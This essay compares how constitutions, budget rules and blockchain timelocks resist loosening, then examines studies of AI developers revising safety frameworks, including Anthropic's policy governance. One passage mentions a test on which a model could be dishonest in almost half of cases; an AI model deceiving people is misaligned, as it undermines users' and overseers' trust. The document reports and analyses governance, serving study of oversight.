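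Tsebelis concludes that the pattern is stronger for more important amendments, but this conclusion depends on counting the narrower spread among strict countries as part of the evidence. For the average rate alone, the evidence weakens as amendments become more important. The p-value rises from 0.002 for all amendments to 0.039 for those that experts rated as fundamental, and to 0.21 for fundamental amendments in the 72 countries that meet a tougher definition of democracy. Fundamental amendments are rare, so there is little data on them. Some of the narrowing also occurs because amendment rates cannot be negative, so when the average is close to zero, rates cannot fall far below it.

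The two sides also studied different countries. Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, while Tsebelis left them out because a ruler who ignores a constitution has no need to amend it. His choice is sensible for studying what a procedure does when people respect it, but it means his results apply to an AI company only if something makes the company respect its own policy. A company whose policy no court, regulator or independent director can enforce may have more in common with the countries he excluded.

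Even among democracies, nobody assigned amendment procedures at random. People who distrust change may choose a strict procedure, and they would also have proposed few amendments under a lenient one. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture*, tried to measure culture separately, using surveys of national values in 54 countries. More individualistic societies amended more often, and societies that dislike uncertainty amended less. Tsebelis objects that such broad values should show up first in policies more closely related to them. Individualists ought to prefer low taxes, for example, but in the 28 democracies he checked, the more individualistic countries collected more income tax.

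Constitutions written under foreign occupation come closer to a test of the amendment procedure's effect, because the country did not freely choose the procedure. Japan's constitution of 1947 and West Germany's of 1949 both require two-thirds majorities in two chambers for an amendment, and Japan's also requires a referendum. Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times, while Japan has never amended its own. The referendum might explain the difference, but so might Japanese attitudes to the text or German habits of coalition government. Switzerland also requires a referendum, and its voters have approved more than 20 amendments since 2000.

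### Two votes with an election between them

Sweden's procedure for amending its constitution is a clear example of a cooling period. The parliament, the Riksdag, must pass an amendment twice in identical words, with a general election between the votes. The Riksdag explains in *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026) that the procedure is meant to protect democracy and leave time for reflection. The constitution also requires at least nine months between the proposal's arrival in parliament and the election, unless a parliamentary committee allows less. This gives voters time to learn what their new representatives will be deciding.

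On 20 May 2026 the Riksdag approved a package that made abortion a constitutional right. The package also loosened two existing protections, by letting lawmakers restrict criminal associations and strip some people with dual nationality of their Swedish citizenship. *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) reports that the new Riksdag, elected in September, approved the package on 11 November. The wording had to be identical both times, so the new Riksdag could accept or reject the package but not add anything to it. If it had done nothing, the package would not have become law.

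The Riksdag held final votes on several other amendments that day and passed all of them, according to *Ja till ändring av grundlagen* (Johansson, 2026), a report for the Swedish newspaper Syre. One gives the government more power in peacetime crises, which critics fear a future government could abuse. The wait may still have had an effect. Politicians who know that a proposal must survive an election may never introduce one they expect to lose, and such proposals would not appear in the voting record. The procedure may also have led the parties to negotiate a wider agreement before the first vote.

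Swedish politicians evidently thought that the wait was not enough. On 4 November 2026 the Riksdag took the final vote to make future amendments harder, as described in *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026). At least half of the 349 members (175) will have to support an amendment at the first vote, and two-thirds (233) at the second. The new rule, due to start on 1 April 2027, is itself part of the constitution, so a later parliament would need the same two-thirds to abolish it. The Sweden Democrats opposed the change in committee, according to the Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om stärkt skydd för demokratin* (2026).

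The election requirement gives voters a chance to replace a majority that has gone too far, and the two-thirds threshold protects the opposition even if that majority wins again. *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, by Madeleine Rogers and Bisarya, warns particularly about one-time majorities, which win a single election and use it to rewrite the rules of political competition in their favour.

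Some waiting periods also change who benefits from a decision. In 1985 the French government replaced the electoral system by ordinary law, and the next majority switched it back in 1986. In Greece, a new electoral law applies to the next election only if two-thirds of parliament support it. Otherwise it applies from the election after that, when the parties that passed it can't be sure it will still help them. The most recent amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after an election, so they cannot vote themselves an immediate rise. *Most Americans favor big changes to the political system* (DeSilver and Gramlich, 2026) recounts that Congress sent this amendment to the states in 1789, but not enough of them ratified it until 1992, after a college student had revived it in the 1980s.

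These delays can take away the gain from loosening a rule, whereas the thirty-day wait in the earlier model only postponed the developer's gain by a month. An AI company could do the same by applying a looser testing rule only to models whose training begins after the change. Its executives would then gain nothing for the model waiting to launch, and would have to defend the change as a policy for models that do not exist yet.

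A delay of this kind can still fail if the people it binds control the event that ends it. Greece's governing New Democracy party passed a new electoral law in 2020 without two-thirds support, so the election of May 2023 took place under the old system. The party won 146 of the 300 seats, declined to form a coalition, and went into a second election five weeks later. The new law applied to that election, and the party won 158 seats with nearly the same share of the vote. An AI company might end such a delay by restarting the last stage of training and calling the result a new model.

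### When change moves somewhere else

Lawyers have long argued that when a constitution is hard to amend, courts, legislatures and officials instead change what the text means or how it works in practice. David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made a strong version of this argument in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2001), claiming that after its early decades, American constitutional law would have turned out much the same if nobody had been able to amend the text.

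Strauss relied on amendments that failed but whose aims were achieved anyway. The Supreme Court struck down federal laws against child labour in 1918 and 1922. Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 to permit such laws, but too few states ratified it. Congress still passed another child labour law in 1938, and the Court upheld it in 1941. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights for women, fell three states short of ratification in 1982. By then the Court had begun to strike down laws that treated men and women differently, and Strauss thought it hard to say what the amendment would have added.

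He also pointed to amendments that passed but changed little for a long time. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 prohibited racial discrimination in voting, but Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the federal government enforced the right in the 1960s.

Brannon Denning and John Vile replied in *The Relevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2002) that amendments do things that judges cannot. Since 1951, the constitution has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice, and no court could have found that number in the earlier text. Strauss accepted that amendments are useful for settling such precise points. His argument is about broad phrases such as "equal protection", which judges can reinterpret. A company that wants to prevent reinterpretation therefore has a reason to write its promises with numbers and dates.

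Tsebelis makes a different objection in the *Introduction* (2025) to his book. He argues that supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment would not have spent years seeking an amendment if an easier route had led to the same result. He adds that a court can reverse its own interpretation, as the Supreme Court did in 2022 when it withdrew the constitutional right to abortion it had recognised in 1973. The Court could not have done so as easily if the right had been written into the text. This shows that reinterpretation is less secure than amendment, but not that it is rare. Supporters of equal rights campaigned in the courts and for the amendment at the same time, and they made more progress in the courts.

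Reinterpretation can also become hard to undo. The legal scholar Thomas Merrill argues in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) that when nobody can amend a text, judges who update it build up precedents that they cannot overturn without seeming unfaithful to the law. He suggests that where two texts could settle a dispute, judges should use the one that is easier to amend, so that others can correct the result. Similarly, a safety committee deciding how to treat a new kind of test could write the answer into a technical guideline that it can revise next year, instead of reinterpreting the company's central promise.

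Japan's government turned to reinterpreting the constitution after it failed to make amendment easier. The constitution renounces war, and governments had long read it as forbidding Japan to fight in defence of an ally. In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed lowering the two-thirds requirement for amendments, but dropped the idea after strong opposition. In 2014 his cabinet announced a new interpretation that allowed Japan to defend an ally in some circumstances. The amendment procedure kept the text intact, but the government got much of what it wanted without an amendment.

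In 1962 the French government ignored the procedure for amending its constitution. President Charles de Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly, and he put the change to a referendum by a route that most constitutional scholars considered illegal. The voters approved it, and according to Tsebelis, the critics then accepted that this approval had cured any irregularity. A workaround can succeed when its result is popular, because few people then want to reverse the result to defend a procedure.

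It is less clear how common displacement is. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Summer 2017 Bulletin* (2017), Tsebelis expects strict amendment rules to give constitutional courts more freedom, because politicians cannot easily overrule a judgment by changing the text. But Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, observe that courts in most countries do not update outdated provisions this way. The effect may be larger in the United States than elsewhere, because its constitution is extremely rigid and its court is unusually powerful. In a company, however, the people who want a looser rule are often the ones who interpret it, which makes displacement easier than in a country with independent judges.

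### Budget rules and their workarounds

Researchers can measure workarounds more easily in public finance, because governments have to publish figures. Many countries limit their own deficits, since politicians are tempted to spend now and leave the bill to their successors. European Union rules, for example, limit the annual deficit to 3 per cent of national income and total debt to 60 per cent.

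Governments often break budget rules. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, compared member states' budgets since 1998 with the EU's rules and found compliance in only a little over half of cases. *National Numerical Fiscal Rules: Not Complied With, But Still Effective?* (2015), by the economist Wolf Heinrich Reuter, found a similar rate for rules that European countries had set for themselves. But it also found that budgets moved closer to the limits after a country adopted them, so a rule that governments break half the time may still restrain them. Similarly, a deadline might make an AI company test more thoroughly even if it finishes the tests a week late.

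Enforcement is weak partly because those who judge violations expect to be accused of them later. In November 2003, EU finance ministers suspended disciplinary proceedings against France and Germany, which had both exceeded the deficit limit. Several of the ministers had reason to think that their own countries might someday need the same leniency. Two years later, the member states loosened the rules. AI companies that review one another's safety policies could be tempted to be lenient for the same reason.

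When an escape clause suspends budget rules, someone has to decide when the emergency is over. The EU activated its general escape clause in March 2020, when the pandemic had plainly made the normal limits unworkable. The clause stayed in force until the end of 2023, although the EU's economic output had returned to its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise in energy prices had given governments new reasons to keep it. If the clause expired on a fixed date, governments would at least have to argue for each extension.

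Outsiders can check for creative accounting by comparing a government's deficit with the rise in its debt. If a government reports a deficit of 30 billion euros, its debt should rise by about 30 billion. If the debt rises by 50 billion, the other 20 billion does not appear in the deficit. Some of these gaps have innocent causes, such as changes in exchange rates. But *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) found evidence that EU governments used them to make their deficits look smaller once the rules limited deficits. Outsiders could run a similar check on an AI company that promises to test every model before release, by comparing the number of models it has released with the number of completed tests it can show.

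### How Germany loosened its debt brake in 17 days

Germany's debt brake shows a government moving from one way of loosening a rule to another. Parliament added the brake to the constitution in 2009, limiting the federal deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 per cent of national income, with an escape clause for emergencies. The government used the clause every year from 2020 to 2023. It also tried to move permission to borrow 60 billion euros, which parliament had granted for the pandemic, into a fund for climate spending in later years. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled this unconstitutional in November 2023. After the ruling blocked that transfer, politicians who wanted to spend more had to persuade two-thirds of both chambers to change the text.

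In the election of 23 February 2025, the Alternative for Germany and the Left Party together won 216 of the 630 seats, just over a third and enough to block any constitutional amendment in the new parliament. The old parliament could still vote until the new one met, which was due to happen on 25 March. On 4 March, the Christian Democrats, whose manifesto had promised to keep the debt brake, agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it. The United States had just cast doubt on its support for Ukraine and for European defence, and both parties said Germany had to rearm quickly.

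They needed the Greens' votes to reach two-thirds, and the Greens secured 100 billion euros for climate spending in return. On 18 March the outgoing lower house passed the amendment with more than 510 votes; 489 were needed. The upper house, which represents the states, approved it three days later. The amendment exempts defence spending above 1 per cent of national income from the limit, allows the states to run small deficits, and permits a separate fund of 500 billion euros for infrastructure.

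The threshold forced the two larger parties to bargain with a third, but it did not slow them down, because requiring wide agreement does not impose a wait. The United States has one of the world's strictest procedures, but in 1971 it took less than six months for Congress to propose and the states to ratify an amendment lowering the voting age to 18, as DeSilver and Gramlich report. Under a rule like Sweden's, Germany's new parliament would have had to confirm the change, and the two parties with a blocking third could have stopped it. Whether that would have been better depends on how urgent the rearmament was, and on whether an outgoing parliament should make such a decision after voters have chosen its successor.

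It is also debatable whether the amendment eroded the rule or corrected it. The legislators who passed the debt brake in 2009 might well have accepted an exception for defence if they had foreseen a major war in Europe and an uncertain American alliance. They would have had less reason to accept the infrastructure fund, because they already knew that roads and bridges wear out. Combining the two in one package made it harder for members of parliament to support the defence exception and reject the fund. An AI company's board could avoid that problem by voting separately on each commitment that a revision would loosen.

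### Delays that software enforces

Countries and companies rely on people to enforce waiting periods, but some blockchain organisations use software. Their members hold tokens that carry votes, and programs on the blockchain control the organisation's money and rules. A timelock is a program that delays an approved change for a fixed period before it takes effect.

The lending service Compound published a timelock that many other projects copied. After a vote, the approved change enters a public queue, where anyone can read exactly what it will do. The program blocks the change for at least two days. If nobody triggers the change within 14 days after the wait ends, it expires. A change that shortens the wait must go through the timelock too.

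The delay gives members notice and a chance to leave. Someone who thinks a change will endanger their savings can withdraw the money before the change takes effect, without having to win a vote. The prospect of withdrawals may also deter the majority from proposing changes many members would hate. For this to work, the delay has to be longer than a withdrawal takes, and somebody has to check the queue of pending changes.

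A waiting period helps only if people can use it to respond. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than 50 million dollars, into a separate account. The fund's rules blocked withdrawals from that account for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to debate what to do. Most of them adopted a new version of the software that returned the money. In April 2022, by contrast, the finance project Beanstalk lost its funds to a harmful proposal that nobody stopped during a one-day wait.

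The rescue of The DAO's money also shows that code can be changed. Ethereum's users got around one program by changing the system it ran on. Those who thought this set a dangerous precedent kept the old version going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Many projects also build in a faster way to make changes in emergencies. On Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, nine of the twelve members of an elected security council can make urgent changes without the usual delay.

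In the software version of multi-party approval, a program acts only if enough people sign with their own secret keys, such as three out of five. The software counts signatures but has no way to check whether the signers are independent. The Ronin network, which served an online game, required five of nine keys to release money. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four of them. In November 2021 another organisation temporarily allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, and nobody withdrew the permission when it was no longer needed. When attackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022, they obtained the five signatures they needed and took about 600 million dollars.

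Separate approvers can also all make the same mistake. In February 2025, several employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit signed what their screens showed as a routine transfer. Attackers had tampered with the website they all used to review it, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion.

An AI company could copy the public queue and the protected waiting period, but notice would help only some of the people a rule change affects. Customers could cancel their contracts during the wait, and employees could object or resign. Members of the public who might be harmed by a dangerous model cannot protect themselves by withdrawing, as depositors can, so they would need someone with the power to stop the change.

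## What tracing the text of AI safety frameworks shows

Anyone can read a pending change in Compound's public queue before it takes effect. When an AI developer revises its safety framework, it usually publishes only the finished document and, if it chooses, a description of the changes, so readers have to compare the old and new texts to find out what happened to a particular commitment. Zhu did this for seven developers in September 2026 and found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. Where developers described their revisions at all, they clearly identified little more than a third of the changes. These are the first systematic figures on how safety frameworks change, but they measure wording rather than conduct, and language models did much of the coding.

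### Following a promise between versions

Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, some from the Internet Archive, along with the changelogs, announcements and redlines that described each revision. Five of the developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had never issued a second labelled version. The other seven had issued enough versions to form 19 consecutive pairs for comparison, and the main results come from 12 of those pairs.

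The study tracks individual commitments, meaning any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must", "aim to" or only "may". For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the passage in the later version that governed the same thing, even if it had moved to another section. Zhu then classed the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Relocated commitments survived only in a separate document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu classed commitments that appeared only in the later version as added. This produced 710 entries, in which a commitment that went through several revisions appears several times.

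Only changes that met Zhu's six-part test of materiality counted. Dropping an item from a list that began with "including" was material, because the list defined the commitment's scope, but dropping one from a list that began with "for example" was not, unless the underlying rule also changed. A commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counted as weakened.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own description of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

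- The developer announced the change. Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- The developer partially announced it. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and the new version requires this only every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence", which leaves readers to guess whether the discussions will be more or less frequent.
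- The developer was silent about it. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Its next version made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the description does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, because a vague mention can count either for or against the developer. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number of silent ones and *P* the number that the developer partially announced, then:

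strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

A threshold in Google DeepMind's framework shows how much judgement the coding takes. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, published in September 2025, covers a model that "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates". Zhu matched the two passages because they define the same threshold, and coded it as weakened because the new wording gives no figure or base years. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of such thresholds, which directs readers to the right part of the document, but it didn't say that this one had become looser. The change is therefore partially announced, and counts as silent in the strict rate but not in the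 lenient one.

Part of that decision is open to dispute, because the figure "2x" followed "e.g.", and under Zhu's own rules removing an example is not material if the rule stays the same. But DeepMind also removed the word "can". That edit is material on its own, because a model that is able to speed up research now reaches the threshold only once somebody has used it that way.

### More loosening than tightening, but many additions

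Across the 12 comparisons, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 70 to 80) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The result does not depend on any one company, since leaving out each developer in turn gives a share between 67 and 78 per cent. Leaving out the commitments that moved in both directions lowers the share to 70 per cent.

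Of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, developers loosened about 43 per cent, made 14 per cent stricter and left 43 per cent materially the same. The loosened commitments are therefore about three-quarters of those that changed, but less than half of the total.

The 75 per cent figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If every addition counted as tightening, loosening would make up 230 of 479 changes, or 48 per cent. That assumption favours the developers, because a new sentence may promise very little, and 57 of the additions came from one revision by Meta. Still, the frameworks gained many commitments while existing ones were getting looser. Whether they became weaker overall depends on which commitments mattered most, and a count doesn't show that because it gives a promise to halt training the same weight as a promise to review the document twice a year.

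| Revision | Material changes, including additions | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Share of changes to existing commitments that loosened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
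| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions together | 88 | no description | no description | 65% |

Google DeepMind and Meta are the main exceptions. When DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, it strengthened 10 existing commitments and loosened 6. Meta strengthened 13 and loosened 11 in its revision that month. One of xAI's four revisions also strengthened more existing commitments than it loosened, but it changed only four.

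Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026 contained more material changes than any other revision that Zhu traced. The company loosened 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Of these 86 changes, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Among those 27, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, but did not connect that document with those commitments in its description. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions, but not for this one.

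Several companies also removed numbers from their frameworks. Besides DeepMind's "2x", Anthropic dropped a rule that called for a full assessment when a model was notably better on risk-related tests, defined as a fourfold increase in a measure of effective computing power. Naver dropped a rule that called for an early evaluation after a sixfold gain in performance. In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with a general statement about acceptable risk. Removing a number usually gives a company more room to reinterpret a promise, but a number can also be a poor measure. xAI's old limit allowed a model to be dishonest in almost half of the cases on one test, so it cannot have restrained the company much.

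### What developers tell their readers

xAI published no description of any of its four revisions, so they have no silent revision rate. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and were silent about 118. The strict rate is therefore 252 out of 392, or 64 per cent (with an interval from 59 to 69), and the lenient rate is 118 out of 392, or 30 per cent (26 to 35).

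Both figures depend on the size of the unit counted. One line in a changelog may cover a section in which ten commitments changed, and it will rarely identify all ten. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. The announcements are therefore more useful for finding which parts of a framework to reread than for learning what happened to a particular commitment.

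Longer descriptions were not much more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but, on the strict reading, did not identify 67 per cent of the changes. DeepMind's 358-word description of version 3.1 did not identify 48 per cent. Descriptions with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. On the strict reading, itemised changelogs did not identify 61 per cent of changes, compared with 70 per cent for prose announcements, a gap that could easily be chance.

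Publishing a redline avoids most of this problem. Zhu separately traced the changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, for which the company published a redline. It marked all five material changes, while the accompanying changelog and version notes omitted two of them on a strict reading. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter. For two of the five changes, Anthropic did not state in anything it published whether the commitment had become stricter or looser.

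Developers seem to have been less clear about loosening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, they were silent about 70 per cent of the changes that loosened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. So developers left out the two kinds of change about equally often, but they tended to describe loosening more vaguely when they did mention it.

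Zhu thinks decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders what they want to see, explains this better than structural secrecy, which would not favour strengthening over loosening. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, because changelog writers may simply be proud of what they have added. The comparison between strengthening and loosening is also weaker than the percentages make it look, because Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened only four existing commitments and OpenAI's revision only two.

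Developers sometimes edit a framework without even changing its version number. Zhu found nine files they had replaced this way. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta's replacement of March 2025 contained two material changes. One narrowed the whole framework from models that match or exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models to only those that exceed them.

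### How reliable the coding is

A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, first coded all 710 entries using rules Zhu had written. Zhu then reviewed 244 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. As a test, the model repeated the task three times without seeing the earlier answers. Its three sets of answers largely agreed with one another, but it labeled many more changes as partially announced than Zhu had. Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, had fresh copies of the model code them again without seeing the earlier codes, and corrected the results.

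These corrections lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67 to 64 per cent, but cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent. The lenient rate depends on telling silence from a vague mention, and many entries were reclassified on that point after a second look. It was also hard to tell a vague mention from a clear one, which is the distinction the strict rate depends on.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Each model's agreement with Zhu's codes was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on what had happened to the commitment. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers necessary even for tentative conclusions. The strict rates for this sample were 52 and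 55 per cent under the models' codes and 58 per cent under Zhu's.

The finding that most changes loosened commitments is therefore more reliable than the finding that most were silent. The claim that developers are vaguer about loosening is the least reliable, because it depends on the distinction that coders found hardest to make.

Only Zhu checked the entries by hand, and Zhu had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. The models were all from one family and followed the same rules, so they may share blind spots, as approvers do when they have all read the same summary. Anthropic makes these models, and its policy was among the documents they coded. The results don't suggest favouritism, since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has one of the highest shares of loosening in the table. But independent coding by people, or by another company's model, would make the figures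 more convincing.

It is also unclear whether 64 per cent is unusual, because nobody has made the same count for banks' risk policies or airlines' safety manuals. Companies in other industries may describe their revisions just as loosely. Since January 2026, California law has required developers to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made any difference.

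### Looser wording and weaker practice

Loosened wording can be a correction rather than erosion, and Zhu's coding does not distinguish the two. Meta's new rule for high-risk models is hard to classify. The people who wrote "Do not release" presumably wanted to keep dangerous capabilities away from the public. They might accept a release if safeguards reduced the danger to a moderate level, as the new text requires. They might also object that Meta now judges its own safeguards while it is keen to launch. DeepMind's removal of "2x" looks less like a correction. A company that found the old measure unworkable would probably replace it with a better one, but outsiders would find it harder to check progress against "historical rates" than against double the 2020–2024 pace.

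Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already compared versions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the two developers that revised their frameworks during the study. Zhu used some of its examples to set the standard for the coding. xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by trying to break them. DeepMind had listed the sources it would use to monitor models after release, but its next version promised only "post-market monitoring". Such edits may not affect what staff do, since a team can keep using the same sources after the list is removed. But if the team stops, outsiders can no longer point to the list.

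Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can decide against one without changing its framework, so a count of textual changes would miss that decision, and the commitments that Zhu found unchanged were not necessarily firm. Some frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, which means a rival's conduct can release a company from its commitments. Stelling and colleagues think this could let standards fall across the whole industry.

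Comparing texts also cannot detect drift in the political scientists' sense. The five developers without a second labelled version had last published a framework in February 2025 or earlier. Zhu's study records no loosening for them, although AI models have changed enormously since then.

The frameworks provide few ways to check whether companies follow them. According to Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve contained no commitment to internal audit. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were adequate. A company could therefore loosen a commitment and still pass such a review by following the looser version.

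### Trackers and report cards

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, called the AI Policy Watchtower, which includes edits the companies did not announce. As Zhu notes, the log records individual changes but does not measure how common they are. An employee or a journalist can still learn of a particular edit from it. Independent copies of the policies are also useful, because a company controls its own archive. The changelog for Anthropic's compliance document describes four versions, but readers cannot check it against the old texts because the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them.

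In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on their safety practices as a whole. Seven outside experts considered evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous limits, and that some now made pausing depend on what competitors do. It also found that developers had published fuller frameworks, which fits the many additions Zhu counted.

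The grades are expert judgements, and the experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given higher grades. But the finding about pause pledges is easier to check than a grade, because the old and new wording is public.

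The index, Zhu, and Stelling and colleagues share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may appear. Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for the index's section on safety frameworks. Zhu borrowed some examples from Stelling and colleagues, and all three read the same company documents. Together they leave little doubt that developers loosened important commitments, but they are not three independent measurements of how much.

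Companies disclosed several of the most prominent changes publicly. Meta listed its new rule on high-risk models in its changelog. OpenAI stated in its changelog that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. Anthropic explained at length in 2026 why it was giving up its promise to pause regardless of what others did. A radio item, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), described the companies in the index as having "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, but "quietly" does not fit these changes.

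An earlier change at Anthropic fits the description better. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if required safeguards were not ready, and allowed two executives to approve temporary measures they judged equally protective. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

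## A detailed case: how Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Several people had to agree to each revision, which could then take effect without a waiting period. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and nine months later it delayed its next model anyway.

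### Who has to agree to a change

The governance section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out how the policy can be changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, so the procedure has become slightly looser.

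There is no cooling period. The board could approve a change in the morning, and Anthropic could publish and apply it that afternoon.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and a majority of the board can each block a change. The Trust can't, because the board only has to consult it. There may be fewer than three independent checks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a co-founder and also sits on the board. Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, and both are also co-founders. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, if two founders want the same thing, they protect a rule no better than one would, so most of the protection has to come from the rest of the board.

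The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and can therefore decide alone what a sentence in the policy means, but would need the board's approval to change it. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. The directors can learn of a convenient interpretation this way, but only after someone has objected to it.

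### The Trust behind the board

Anthropic created the Trust to balance investors' interests against the public's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. If the board weakened the safety policy against the Trust's advice, the trustees could replace the directors they had chosen, but the weaker policy might already be in force by then.

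In October 2026 the Trust had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. If so, its advice on a technical threshold will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell it, just as NASA's upper tiers of approval depended on their subordinates.

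The Trust fills most of the board's seats, but it has also not always had a majority of the sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by a writer using the name loops (2026), described a board of seven seats in early October 2026. The Trust filled four, but one of those had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The remaining six directors could split three against three, and the chief executive would normally break the tie. One of the Trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan, joined on 14 April, seven weeks after the version of the policy that dropped the pause promise took effect.

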